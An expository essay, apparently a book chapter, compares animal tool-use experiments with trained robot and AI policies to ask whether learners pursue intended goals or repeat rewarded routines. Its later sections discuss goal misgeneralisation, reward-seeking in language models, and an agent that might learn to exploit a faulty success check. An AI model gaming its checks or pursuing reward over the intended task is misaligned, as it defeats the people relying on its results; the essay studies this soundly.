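- Two had learned to climb, peck and push, but not to push towards anything. They pushed the box all over the floor. One of them happened to stop in a suitable place after more than 14 minutes, climbed up and pecked.
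- One had the full training, except that the experimenters had not discouraged it from flying at the banana. It jumped and flew for several minutes before it pushed the box into place, and it took about 7 minutes altogether.

With only one or two birds in each group, chance could have affected the times, but the comparison still shows that a quick solution depended on particular earlier training. Epstein and colleagues explained the performance without appealing to insight. In their account, the banana and the box each prompt the behaviour that the bird learned with it, so at first the bird turns from one to the other and looks puzzled. It soon stops stretching for the banana because stretching has never worked from the floor. It then faces the box and starts pushing. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the arrangement in which climbing used to earn food, so it climbs.

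The researchers acknowledged that this explanation left it unclear why the birds pushed towards the banana, since they had learned to push towards a green spot, which looks nothing like a banana. In related experiments, birds that had learned to push towards the spot did not push towards the banana until they had also learned to peck it. Rewards for pecking had apparently made the banana a target for pushing as well, but the experiments don't explain how the effect spread from one action to the other.

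In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) made the problem harder by putting the box behind a closed door. The one pigeon tested had separately learned to open the door, push, climb and peck. It reached the banana after 237 seconds. Before that, it twice climbed onto the box when the box was only halfway across the chamber, and stretched towards the banana without reaching it. Later it pushed the box past the banana and back for more than 50 seconds before climbing. These mistakes fit Epstein's account, in which a roughly familiar arrangement is enough to set off climbing. They fit less well with the idea that the bird knew why the box had to be under the banana, though it may just have misjudged the distance.

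### Two boxes, one of them useless

Cook and Fowler (2013) first repeated the one-box test in *"Insight" in pigeons*. Their pigeons learned to push a wooden box onto a black dot, and separately to stand on a box fastened to the floor and peck a toy banana. In the test, the first bird pushed the box around for the full 20 minutes instead of climbing onto it, even though the box was often close to the banana.

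Cook and Fowler traced this to their training. They had rewarded the bird the moment the box reached the dot, so it had never needed to stop there and may have learned just to push until food came. They had also left out the unrewarded periods without a target that Epstein and colleagues used. They then added two such five-minute periods to each session, and a 2-second delay between the box reaching the dot and the food. After six of these sessions, the bird pushed the box only when there was a dot, and once the box reached it, the bird stopped and seemed to wait for food. In its second test it reached the banana in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer. Its earlier failure may also have helped, but another bird that had the revised training before its first test succeeded at once.

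Directed pushing therefore depended on details of the reward schedule, and a small change to the schedule made it look much more purposeful. To find out whether the birds knew what the box was for, Cook and Fowler trained two pigeons to push two blue boxes to the dot, with equal rewards for each box. One box had a flat top. The other had a funnel and metal studs on top, so a bird couldn't stand on it. In the test, the birds had access to both boxes, and the banana was out of reach. A bird that understood the problem should have ignored the box with the funnel.

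The table shows how far each box moved, and in brackets the percentage of movements that brought it closer to the banana.

| Bird and test | Time to reach banana | Usable box | Unusable box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, one box, second test | 128 s | 27 cm (100%) | – |
| 1A, one box | 166 s | 136 cm (86%) | – |
| 3L, one box | 24 s | 45 cm (92%) | – |
| 1A, two boxes, first test | never | 108 cm (53%) | 138 cm (73%) |
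| 1A, two boxes, second test | never | 335 cm (48%) | 237 cm (69%) |
| 3L, two boxes, first test | 214 s | 597 cm (53%) | pushed towards the edge |
| 3L, two boxes, second test | 262 s | 183 cm (75%) | 302 cm (55%) |
| 3L, two boxes, third test | 57 s | 103 cm (55%) | 64 cm (69%) |

Bird 1A had solved the one-box problem but never solved this one. Bird 3L always reached the banana eventually. In its first test it mostly moved the usable box, but this may not have reflected understanding, because it had pushed the unusable box out of the way early on. In the second test it moved the unusable box further. Cook and Fowler concluded that the birds did not really understand what the boxes were for, and that their one-box solutions probably came from chaining learned actions.

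They also checked whether bird 3L could tell the boxes apart, by rewarding it only for moving the unusable one. By the end of the first session it was moving only that box, and it did the same in the next. So it could see the difference between the boxes, but it had not used that difference to reach the banana.

The evidence comes from very few birds. A third pigeon also failed the two-box test, but it hardly touched either box, and Cook and Fowler never confirmed that it could solve the problem with one box. They write that solutions with two boxes were consistently slower than those with one, but bird 3L's time of 57 seconds was faster than either of the other birds' one-box times.

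The test was also demanding for a reason separate from reward history. The birds had learned to stand on other boxes but never on the blue ones, so they had to judge from its appearance that the flat blue box would hold them. Cook and Fowler accept that practice at standing on it might have changed the result. They also suggest that seeing two rewarding objects at once may have made the birds push so much that they seldom climbed. A test with two usable boxes would help to check this. If the birds still pushed both boxes about, the extra box would be the cause of the trouble, whether or not they understood its shape.

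### Tubes with traps

Pigeons rarely handle objects in the wild, so they may be a poor test of whether any animal understands tools. Researchers have tested primates and members of the crow family with the *trap tube*, a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the floor. The animal has to use a stick to push or pull the food out without dropping it into the hole. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli tested capuchin monkeys, which use tools, and concluded in 1994 that the monkeys did not understand the relation between cause and effect.

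Most animals find the task hard. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) lists some of the results. Two of five chimpanzees passed within 140 trials. Three of six New Caledonian crows passed within 150 trials, as did seven of eight rooks, which do not use tools in the wild. A pass after so many trials could also mean that the animal has learned a rule such as "move the food away from the hole".

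To test for such a rule, experimenters turn the tube over so that the trap is on top, where it can't catch anything. An animal that still avoids the trap seems not to know how it works. But adult humans make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't show that an animal lacks understanding. The animal also loses no food by avoiding a harmless trap, so it has little reason to stop.

Small changes to the task have large effects on the result. Apes that mostly failed when they had to push the food did much better when they could pull it, and in one study they all passed when they didn't need a tool. So at least some of the earlier failures happened because it was hard to handle the stick while watching the trap.

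### Crows that raise the water level

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery tested rooks on a similar problem, with a worm floating out of reach in a tube of water. The rooks had dropped stones before, though not into water, and they solved the problem by dropping stones into the tube without further training. They came to prefer large stones to small ones, and to drop stones into water rather than sawdust.

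Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, tested whether wild-caught crows would drop stones into a tube to get food. The species makes tools from sticks and leaves but is not known to use stones. None of the first four crows tested dropped a stone without training. The researchers then put stones on a ledge by the top of the tube, where a crow reaching for the food was likely to knock them in. After an average of about 12 such accidents, the crows began to drop stones on purpose.

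When they had a choice of stones, the crows dropped only eight small ones across all trials. In the first five trials, they put down, unused, 62 per cent of the small stones they picked up. Two crows rejected small stones before they had seen what one did to the water. With blocks of equal size, three of the four crows rejected a floating polystyrene block before they had dropped one. A reward history with those objects cannot explain these early rejections, because the crows had none.

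The crows did less well on other choices. Given water and sand, they dropped 61 per cent of their stones into the water over the first five trials. When the alternative to water was an empty tube with food taped inside, they dropped only 20 per cent of their stones into the water in the first trial. By then they had a good deal of experience with rising water, but they still had to learn that stones would not lift food stuck in an empty tube.

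Taylor and colleagues also tested whether crows preferred large stones only because food had followed them. Three crows had to find meat in one of two identical tubes lying on a table. A large stone always marked the tube with the meat, and a small one marked the empty tube. The crows chose correctly in 46 per cent of 20 trials, no better than guessing, although they had used large stones for 88 per cent of their first 20 stone drops. The researchers argue that ordinary associative learning should have worked in both tasks, because the large stone went with food equally reliably in each.

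The same control with sand and water produced no such contrast. The crows were right 56 per cent of the time when searching and 58 per cent when dropping stones, because one strongly preferred the sand. The stone control also changed more than the causal link. In the dropping task, a crow held the stone in its beak and saw the food rise at once, whereas in the searching task the stone just lay in front of a tube. Timing and attention affect associative learning, so an associative account could also predict slower learning in the searching task.

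Lucy Cheke and colleagues' study of Eurasian jays partly meets this objection because the birds dropped stones in every version of the task. According to Jelbert and colleagues, at least one jay did better than chance on every task where the stones raised water. No jay learned to choose a tube by colour when colour was the only clue to which one would bring food.

### What the crows could not do

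Jelbert and colleagues set New Caledonian crows six problems, including two intended to be harder. In one of these two, the crows could drop blocks into a narrow tube, where each block raised the water by 8 millimetres, or a wide one, where each raised it by only 2. The other used a *U-tube*. The food floated in a middle tube too narrow for stones, with a wider tube on each side. A hidden pipe connected one of the outer tubes to the middle one, so stones dropped into that outer tube raised the food. Coloured markers distinguished the two outer tubes.

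In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014), Logan, Jelbert and colleagues repeated the problems with other crows and changed some details. The table shows the percentage of objects the crows used correctly over 20 trials and how many of Logan and colleagues' crows passed.

| Correct choice | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues | Crows that passed |
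|---|---|---|---|
| Water, not sand | 76% | 74% | 3 of 5 |
| Sinking object, not floating | 88% | 85% | 6 of 6 |
| Solid object, not hollow | 89% | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Narrow tube, not wide | 39% | 64% | 4 of 6 |
| Wide tube with high water, not narrow with low | 87% | 79% | 3 of 4 |
| U-tube, hidden pipe | 49% | 47% | 1 of 5 |
| U-tube, visible pipe | not tested | 44% | 0 of 5 |

The 39 per cent is misleading because a crow that began with the wide tube needed more blocks to finish. Jelbert and colleagues' crows chose the narrow tube first in 56 per cent of trials, which is close to chance. They had 12 blocks and could eventually get the food from either tube. Logan and colleagues provided only four blocks, enough to get the food from the narrow tube but not the wide one, and four of six crows learned to use the narrow tube. This shows that those crows could tell the tubes apart, but they could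 have learned the choice from reward alone.

The one crow that passed the U-tube test failed when the experimenters removed the coloured markers and exposed the pipe. The crow had probably learned which colour brought food. But the crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so they may have failed the visible version because they did not attend to it, rather than because they could not reason about it.

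Jelbert and colleagues interpreted the earlier U-tube failures differently, suggesting that the crows had some idea of how water should behave and that this stopped them from learning a rule that seemed to contradict it. On that interpretation, both passing the ordinary tasks and failing this one count as evidence of causal understanding, so the failure is only weak evidence unless other explanations can be excluded. The researchers themselves point out that a crow had to watch two places at once, and that the tubes stood closer together than in the other tasks.

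Logan and colleagues also found a problem with one of the crows' best results. They gave the crows solid and hollow objects of equal weight to tip a platform, a task in which both worked equally well. The crows, including three that had not yet done the water tasks, still used solid objects 95 per cent of the time. They may just have liked handling solid objects, perhaps because these resembled the stones used in training. A similar preference for heavy objects could explain why Taylor and colleagues' crows rejected polystyrene before trying it.

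That preference would have to be limited to certain tasks. The same crows had learned to choose heavy objects for the water task, but when they had to probe a crevice for food, where weight made no difference, they used heavy and light rigid tools equally often. They used a limp piece of string for only 7 per cent of their probes.

### When reward and function disagree

In most of these tasks, the object that works is also the one that brings food. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*, separated an object's functionality from its reward history. In their illustration, a metal hammer may fail because the nail is bent, and an inflatable one may succeed because someone has drilled a large hole. A learner who relies on past results would then choose the inflatable hammer for the next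 nail, while one who noticed how hard each hammer hit would choose the metal one.

Their experiment tested 184 children aged 4 to 11. Each child tried four sets of objects in different containers of water. One set sank and raised a floating token, which the child could exchange for a sticker. Another set sank just as well, but the container leaked or the token was trapped, so the child won nothing. A third set did not raise the water, but the experimenter brought the token within reach anyway, for example by adding water with a syringe. The fourth set did not raise the water, and the child won nothing. For each possible pair of sets, the children then chose which objects to use in an ordinary tube. They didn't find out how well their choices worked until they had made all of them.

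The choices of 4-year-olds were indistinguishable from guessing. With age, the children relied more on whether an object had raised the water, and among those aged 10 and over, function alone predicted their choices best. Reward history alone did not predict choices significantly better than the alternatives at any age. But even in the oldest group, only 37.5 per cent chose by function at least 95 per cent of the time. An animal that sometimes goes by past rewards may still understand function, since most of these children were inconsistent too.

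In *Rats' (Rattus norvegicus) tool manipulation ability exceeds simple patterned behavior*, Nagano (2019) tested whether rats could use a rake in a direction they had never practised. Eight rats learned to pull rakes that already had food beside or in front of the blade. In the test, the rake lay in the middle and the food was off to one side, 2 centimetres closer to the rat than the blade was, so the rat had to move the rake sideways before pulling. Three of the eight moved it towards the food significantly more often than away from it. If all eight had been guessing, the chance of three such results would have been less than 1 per cent. They did not improve during the 40 trials, so they probably hadn't learned the movement during the test.

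The rats were clumsy, and none got the food in more than 37.5 per cent of trials. Nagano acknowledges that the successful rats may have moved the rake until the scene looked like one that had earned food in training. These rats came from the group of four whose training had changed partway through, which may have made them pay more attention to where the food was.

Earlier, in training, the rats had to choose between a rake that would bring food and one that would not. Even in the later sessions, some chose the useless rake when there was no food near it. Nagano suggests that the rake itself had become rewarding. One of the three rats that later passed the sideways test was still getting only about half of these choices right, no better than guessing. Moving a rake in the right direction evidently did not require being able to choose the right rake.

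### Learned associations or some grasp of cause

An associative account, in which animals repeat what has been rewarded and extend it to similar situations, fits the pigeons' behaviour well. It predicts that birds without one of the trained actions will fail, that careless timing of food can produce endless pushing, and that two boxes with equal rewards will both attract a bird. It also explains why a crow could use the coloured markers on the U-tube but not the pipe.

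The associative account explains less well why some crows rejected small stones and floating blocks before seeing their effects, and why birds learned quickly when stones moved the food but not when a colour only marked it. A preference for stone-like objects might explain the rejected blocks, and differences in attention might explain the slower learning, but each explanation needs its own evidence. If "similar" can mean whatever the animal turns out to treat alike, the associative account can be fitted to almost any result.

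Causal understanding explains those results more easily, but it doesn't explain the crows' first attempts well. Birds that had used stones to raise water put most of their stones into an empty tube. In Jelbert and colleagues' study, every crow began by dropping at least three blocks into a narrow tube with too little water to bring the food within reach. A bird that understood displacement should have avoided these mistakes. Similarly, a pigeon that understood boxes should have left the one with the funnel alone. Supporters can reply that understanding may be partial, but then they need to specify in advance which tasks an animal should pass.

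Taylor and colleagues suggest that a causal connection between an object and the food is necessary for rapid learning, or at least makes it much easier. This is a more modest claim than that crows know how water rises. It would explain why the crows needed a few trials on most problems and then improved quickly, but not why some of them rejected objects before they had any experience with them.

Loissel and colleagues' method could help to show whether trained crows know what a tool is for. An experimenter could let a crow drop sinking blocks into a leaking tube, where they brought no food, and floating blocks into a tube where someone secretly added water to raise the food within reach. The crow would then choose between the two kinds of block for an ordinary tube, and the experimenter would remove the food before the crow could learn from the result. If the crow took the sinking blocks,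 it would be choosing against its reward history. The experimenter would first have to check that the crow didn't just prefer to pick up heavy things, using a task in which both kinds worked equally well.

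## Whether trained robots pursue the goal or repeat a routine

Suppose two designers train the hammer arm in identical simulators. One wants the nail driven. The other only wants the hammer to come down hard on the spot on the board where the nail always stands. If both designers reward the same attempts and training starts from the same random numbers, the learning software receives the same observations, actions and rewards, and it produces identical networks. Neither network can therefore reflect its own designer's wish rather than the other's.

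In this strict form, the argument holds only if the two rewards also agree on failed attempts. A glancing blow that bends the nail would earn reward only from the second designer, and a few such attempts early in training could distinguish the two goals. Once the arm hits the nail squarely every time, the same action serves both goals in every state the arm encounters. Further reward then strengthens the swing without favouring either goal.

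Skalse and colleagues showed that an observer cannot always work out the reward from perfect behaviour. Similarly, perfect performance in training does not determine which goal the policy will pursue elsewhere. That depends on the network and the algorithm, which may favour whichever goal is easier to learn.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this problem experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a series of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places,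 the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new situation the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. It also differs from reward hacking, because the reward was correct in every level and the agent missed much of that reward in the test.

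Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If the nail stood elsewhere in 2 per cent of the hammer arm's episodes, an arm that always struck the usual spot would lose only about 0.02 of its average reward, but those are the episodes in which aiming at the nail brings more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

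A little variety in training is not always enough. In another game, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

The results also need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50 per cent. The small difference could have come from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, an arm that always strikes the same spot will hit some of the moved nails by chance.

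In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned reward only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. It did this without ever having been rewarded for picking up a key, so removing the hammer arm's bonus for a firm grip may not stop the arm from gripping a hammer it does not need.

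In a fourth experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. During training, seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same reward, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on which goal the designer intended.

The researchers also examined the CoinRun agent's value estimates, which are its predictions of future reward. These were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. But when the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the estimates peaked just before the wall. A designer who inspected only the hammer arm's value estimates could therefore misjudge what the arm pursues when it follows its policy.

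To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid came from pursuing some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule. The probability was more than 99.9 per cent for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

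### Whether the agent comes to seek reward

Another possibility is that training produces an agent that wants the reward itself. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the common assumption that it will. Turner's argument concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly. In their simplest form, they change the network's weights after an action by

η × G × ∇ log π(a | s),

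where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, G is the return and η sets the size of the change. The return only multiplies the change. It determines how strongly the software reinforces an action, but the policy need not observe it or represent it.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When the reward arrives, the robot's active computations mostly concern rubbish, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but past rewards have not given it a tendency to press the button. Turner reserves "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

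In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replied that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should select that policy. Turner answers that a real learner doesn't try everything, so it may never discover the advantage. Steve Byrnes added that an agent that already wants to finish the task might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the task. For example, if people rate the results, an agent can nearly always get slightly more reward by considering what will impress them.

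Reinforcement could strengthen the hammer arm's tendency to aim at the nail, to aim at the nail's usual spot, or to repeat a fixed swing, so Turner's essay does not show that a trained agent will pursue the intended goal. Because the arm observes nothing about its reward, it has little opportunity to seek the reward itself.

The dispute matters more for language models, which learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. For this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he notes in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that different motives can produce identical behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats wanting reward as only one of several similar motives that training might produce.

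Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate these two motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained models on invented documents about what the grader rewards and checked whether their behaviour changed to match. In one comparison, an early version of a model made a particular choice 40 per cent of the time under one belief and 24 per cent under the other. A version from later in reinforcement learning was far more sensitive to the belief. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though the experiments used language models rather than robot arms.

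### Reaching for an object that is not there

Most of the relevant tests on robots use vision-language-action models. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined three of them: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. All three do well on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which success rates above 90 per cent are common. But LIBERO tests a robot on the same tasks it trained on, with the objects moved almost imperceptibly.

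In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters.

These are illustrations without success counts. The third is also hard to judge because nobody has defined the right response to "xxx", and picking up the usual bottle might be a reasonable guess. Reaching for a missing bottle is better evidence that the robot is repeating a routine.

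Zhou and colleagues also moved the objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts up to about 0.4. The arm often went to the object's old position, which suggests that clumsy grasping did not cause all the failures. The robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

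In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), Vo, Hanyu and colleagues counted how often a real robot acted when the requested object was absent. They put one object on a table, such as ketchup, and asked for either that object or another one, such as mustard. They used four objects and ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times. A robot guided by the instruction should have left the object alone in the 12 combinations that didn't match, but when controlled by π0, π0.5 or a variant called π0-FAST, the robot often picked it up more than 75 per cent of the time.

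In a separate test with 100 attempts per model, π0.5 correctly held back in at most about 40 per cent of attempts, and the other unmodified models in about 10 to 15 per cent. Vo and colleagues then added a vision-language model that finds the requested object and hides everything else from the robot policy. With this addition, two of the policies held back about 95 per cent of the time. The improvement shows that the policies had been failing to match the words to the object, but the added model now does most of that matching for them.

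### Changing the instruction but not the scene

When the requested object is missing, the robot may grasp something anyway because it has never learned to do nothing. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, avoided this problem by asking for another object that was visible and within reach. They changed only the name of the object in the request. Each scene kept the same starting arrangement, and the robot still had to pick something up and put it in the same place.

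They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will look. The table shows which object the robot went for after the change.

| Setting and model | Object now requested | Object originally requested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
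| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

A lack of skill can't easily explain these results. The robots usually completed the old task, and in simulation their training had included every object they could be asked for.

The instruction still had some influence. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the names of objects with random nouns, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and measured success at the original task. These are the success rates for π0.5:

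| Task group | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 72.8% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

When given a random sentence, all four models did worst on LIBERO-Goal, succeeding between 4 and 12 per cent of the time. This is probably because the tasks in this group share a scene, so the robot needs the words to tell them apart. In the Object group, the scene usually reveals the task, so a policy can do well in training without learning to use the object's name. *LIBERO-PRO*'s claim that nonsense leaves the robot's behaviour almost unchanged therefore holds for only some tasks.

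The researchers then looked for the new instruction inside the networks of π0.5 and GR00T. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the requested object from the network's internal activity. The probe was almost always right, so the networks had not lost the object's name. But it used the part of the network that processes the instruction, where it could have detected "ketchup" even if the network had never connected the word to the bottle on the table.

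Other measurements suggest a weak connection. The researchers converted the activity of each layer into a provisional action. A new instruction changed these actions, but not necessarily towards the right object. In one example, π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the request changed to barbecue sauce. The network's responses to instructions were grouped mainly by object before the final training, but mainly by scene in the middle layers afterwards.

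Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributed to the choice of action. For π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26 to 28 per cent on LIBERO but only 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success on RoboTwin by a third, so the words can matter even when their estimated share is small. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause of the failures.

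### Policies that learned by imitation

None of these failures shows the effects of shaped rewards, because the robots learned the tested tasks by imitating demonstrations. In each of Vo and colleagues' 2,000 demonstrations, a person guided the robot to pick up the only object on the table. Both "pick up what is there" and "pick up what the instruction names" fit every demonstration. The demonstrations therefore didn't determine which rule the robot would learn, just as the two designers' rewards didn't determine what their learners would pursue.

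A comparison of the same robot before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative. Jiang and colleagues compared networks before and after further imitation, not reinforcement learning. SimpleVLA-RL comes closest. In that work, a reward for success led a robot to push a can that it had learned to carry by imitation. Reward can evidently change a copied routine, but the requested result stayed the same, so the case does not show whether the robot would have followed a new request. The same limit applies to AlphaNIST's policies, which assembled parts in orders nobody had prescribed.

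An experimenter could measure how often π0.5 follows a changed instruction, then train three copies of it in the same scenes, one with a reward for success only, one with added rewards for reaching and grasping, and one with more demonstrations. If each scene always has the same target, the policy can earn even a correct success reward without using the instruction. If the target varies, reaching for the wrong object earns less reward, provided that the reaching reward also depends on the instruction.

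The evidence suggests that variety in training matters at least as much as the type of reward. SimToolReal's specialists had the same reward as its general policy but learned only a narrow routine, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal without any reward shaping.

### General AI models in control of a robot

Some researchers now let a general AI model control a robot without training the model on the task. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three camera views, the positions of two robot arms and a tool for sending each hand to a new position. Conventional software calculated the joint movements. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded in 22.48 per cent of 2,100 attempts. The best of 40 trained robot policies averaged 19.34 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88 per cent.

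Astra's advantage was greatest on the tasks that depended most on the instruction. It stacked blocks as described in 40 per cent of attempts and sorted objects by a description in 30 per cent, while no trained policy exceeded 3 per cent on either. But it failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack, while the best trained policy succeeded in 59.3 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Astra's prompt described each task and its scoring stages, and the other policies did not receive this description.

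Zhang, Wang and colleagues also changed the effect of Astra's actions, which is one of the changes included in the working definition of goal understanding. They reversed the coordinate directions, so a command to move one way sent the hand the other way. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight scenes. In one of these, its output included a note that its estimate of forward and backward had been wrong. With random errors averaging 10 centimetres in every movement, it succeeded in three of eight. Astra could already solve the scenes and had one attempt at each, so the test shows that it can sometimes adjust but not how reliably. Tests on real robots ended early after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

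Other general systems have done much better on real robots. The system in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested AMP1, an Apple system that lets a general model examine camera images, write code and move the robot, with no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. Using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6 per cent of attempts on the 120 tasks of the RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 49.2 per cent for the best vision-language-action model on the benchmark's leaderboard.

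AMP1 succeeded without practice in 95.2 per cent of attempts at LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects and changed instructions, while π0.5 succeeded in 34.9 per cent after training on LIBERO demonstrations. In most of AMP1's failures in the Goal group, it stopped because it judged the task complete. Human reviewers found that it had often read the instruction as a person would, while the scoring software applied a rule that wasn't in the instruction, such as how far a drawer must open.

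On a real arm, AMP1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, compared with 49 for the world-action model FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π0.5. Part of the difference came from software that let AMP1 continue after a collision stopped the arm. Such collisions ended the other models' attempts. Without the software, AMP1 still succeeded 94 times. When told to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, AMP1 succeeded in all nine attempts, π0.5 in three and FLUX in two. Both trained models sometimes picked up the hammer.

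AMP1 also adapted its method to the requested result. When a requested block was hidden, it moved objects aside until it found the block. When a mustard bottle stood 4 centimetres out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle closer. These episodes are good evidence that its actions depended on the stated goal, since no demonstration or reward had taught it those movements for those tasks. But Bagherieh and colleagues mostly report them as examples and do not say how often AMP1 tried something similar and failed.

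AMP1 then practised the tasks. It kept notes and code between attempts, and its only feedback after each one was whether it had succeeded. On RoboDojo, up to 48 practice attempts per task raised its success rate in new arrangements from 26.4 to 84.1 per cent. In a task based on mahjong, the instruction did not mention that the tile had to be the right way up. AMP1 inferred the rule by comparing a successful attempt with a failed one, then wrote it down. Its success rate rose from 10 to 100 per cent.

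That rule was harmless, but a system that studies what earns a reward could discover a loophole in the same way. If the hammer arm's success check accepted bent nails, the system's notes might come to include advice to bend them. Bagherieh and colleagues did not test a faulty check, nor did they change a tool's function after practice to see whether the system would abandon its saved code. The second test would be the closest equivalent to testing an overtrained rat, which may keep pressing a lever after the food has lost its value.

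The reported results also do not include an absent-target test like Vo and colleagues', or a task that is already complete when the robot starts. Choosing an ordinary hammer would reveal little, because a general model was trained on text saying that hammers drive nails.

### A test with two hammers

Cook and Fowler rewarded pigeons equally for pushing two boxes and then tested whether the birds would choose the one they could stand on. A similar experiment could test the hammer arm with two tools of the same weight with identical handles, one with a steel head and the other with a foam head that squashes instead of driving a nail.

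Training would have three parts:

1. The arm practises with each tool equally often, picking it up and pressing a button that needs only a light touch. Both tools earn the same reward, and practice continues until the arm succeeds equally often with each.
2. The arm learns to drive nails with a wooden mallet, and to press a glass tile into a frame with a rubber pad. Some nails are already flush, and the arm earns a reward for leaving those alone. The steel and foam tools never appear in these tasks.
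3. The arm practises choosing between other pairs of tools, such as a rake with a blade and one without. Before each choice, a mechanical clamp shows what each tool does. The policy needs a memory so that it can use what it has just seen.

For the test, the experimenter freezes the network, switches off the reward and removes the mallet and the pad. The experimenter then uses the clamp to test the steel and foam tools on a spare nail and a spare tile. The steel head drives the nail but cracks the tile, while the foam head doesn't drive the nail but presses the tile into place without cracking it. Next, the experimenter gives the arm one of three jobs, with both tools equally close, and records the first tool the arm picks up, before it can learn by trying.

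| What guides the arm | Nail standing up | Loose glass tile | Nail already flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended result | steel | foam | neither |
| A preference for steel | steel | steel | steel |
| Past rewards for the two tools | either | either | either |

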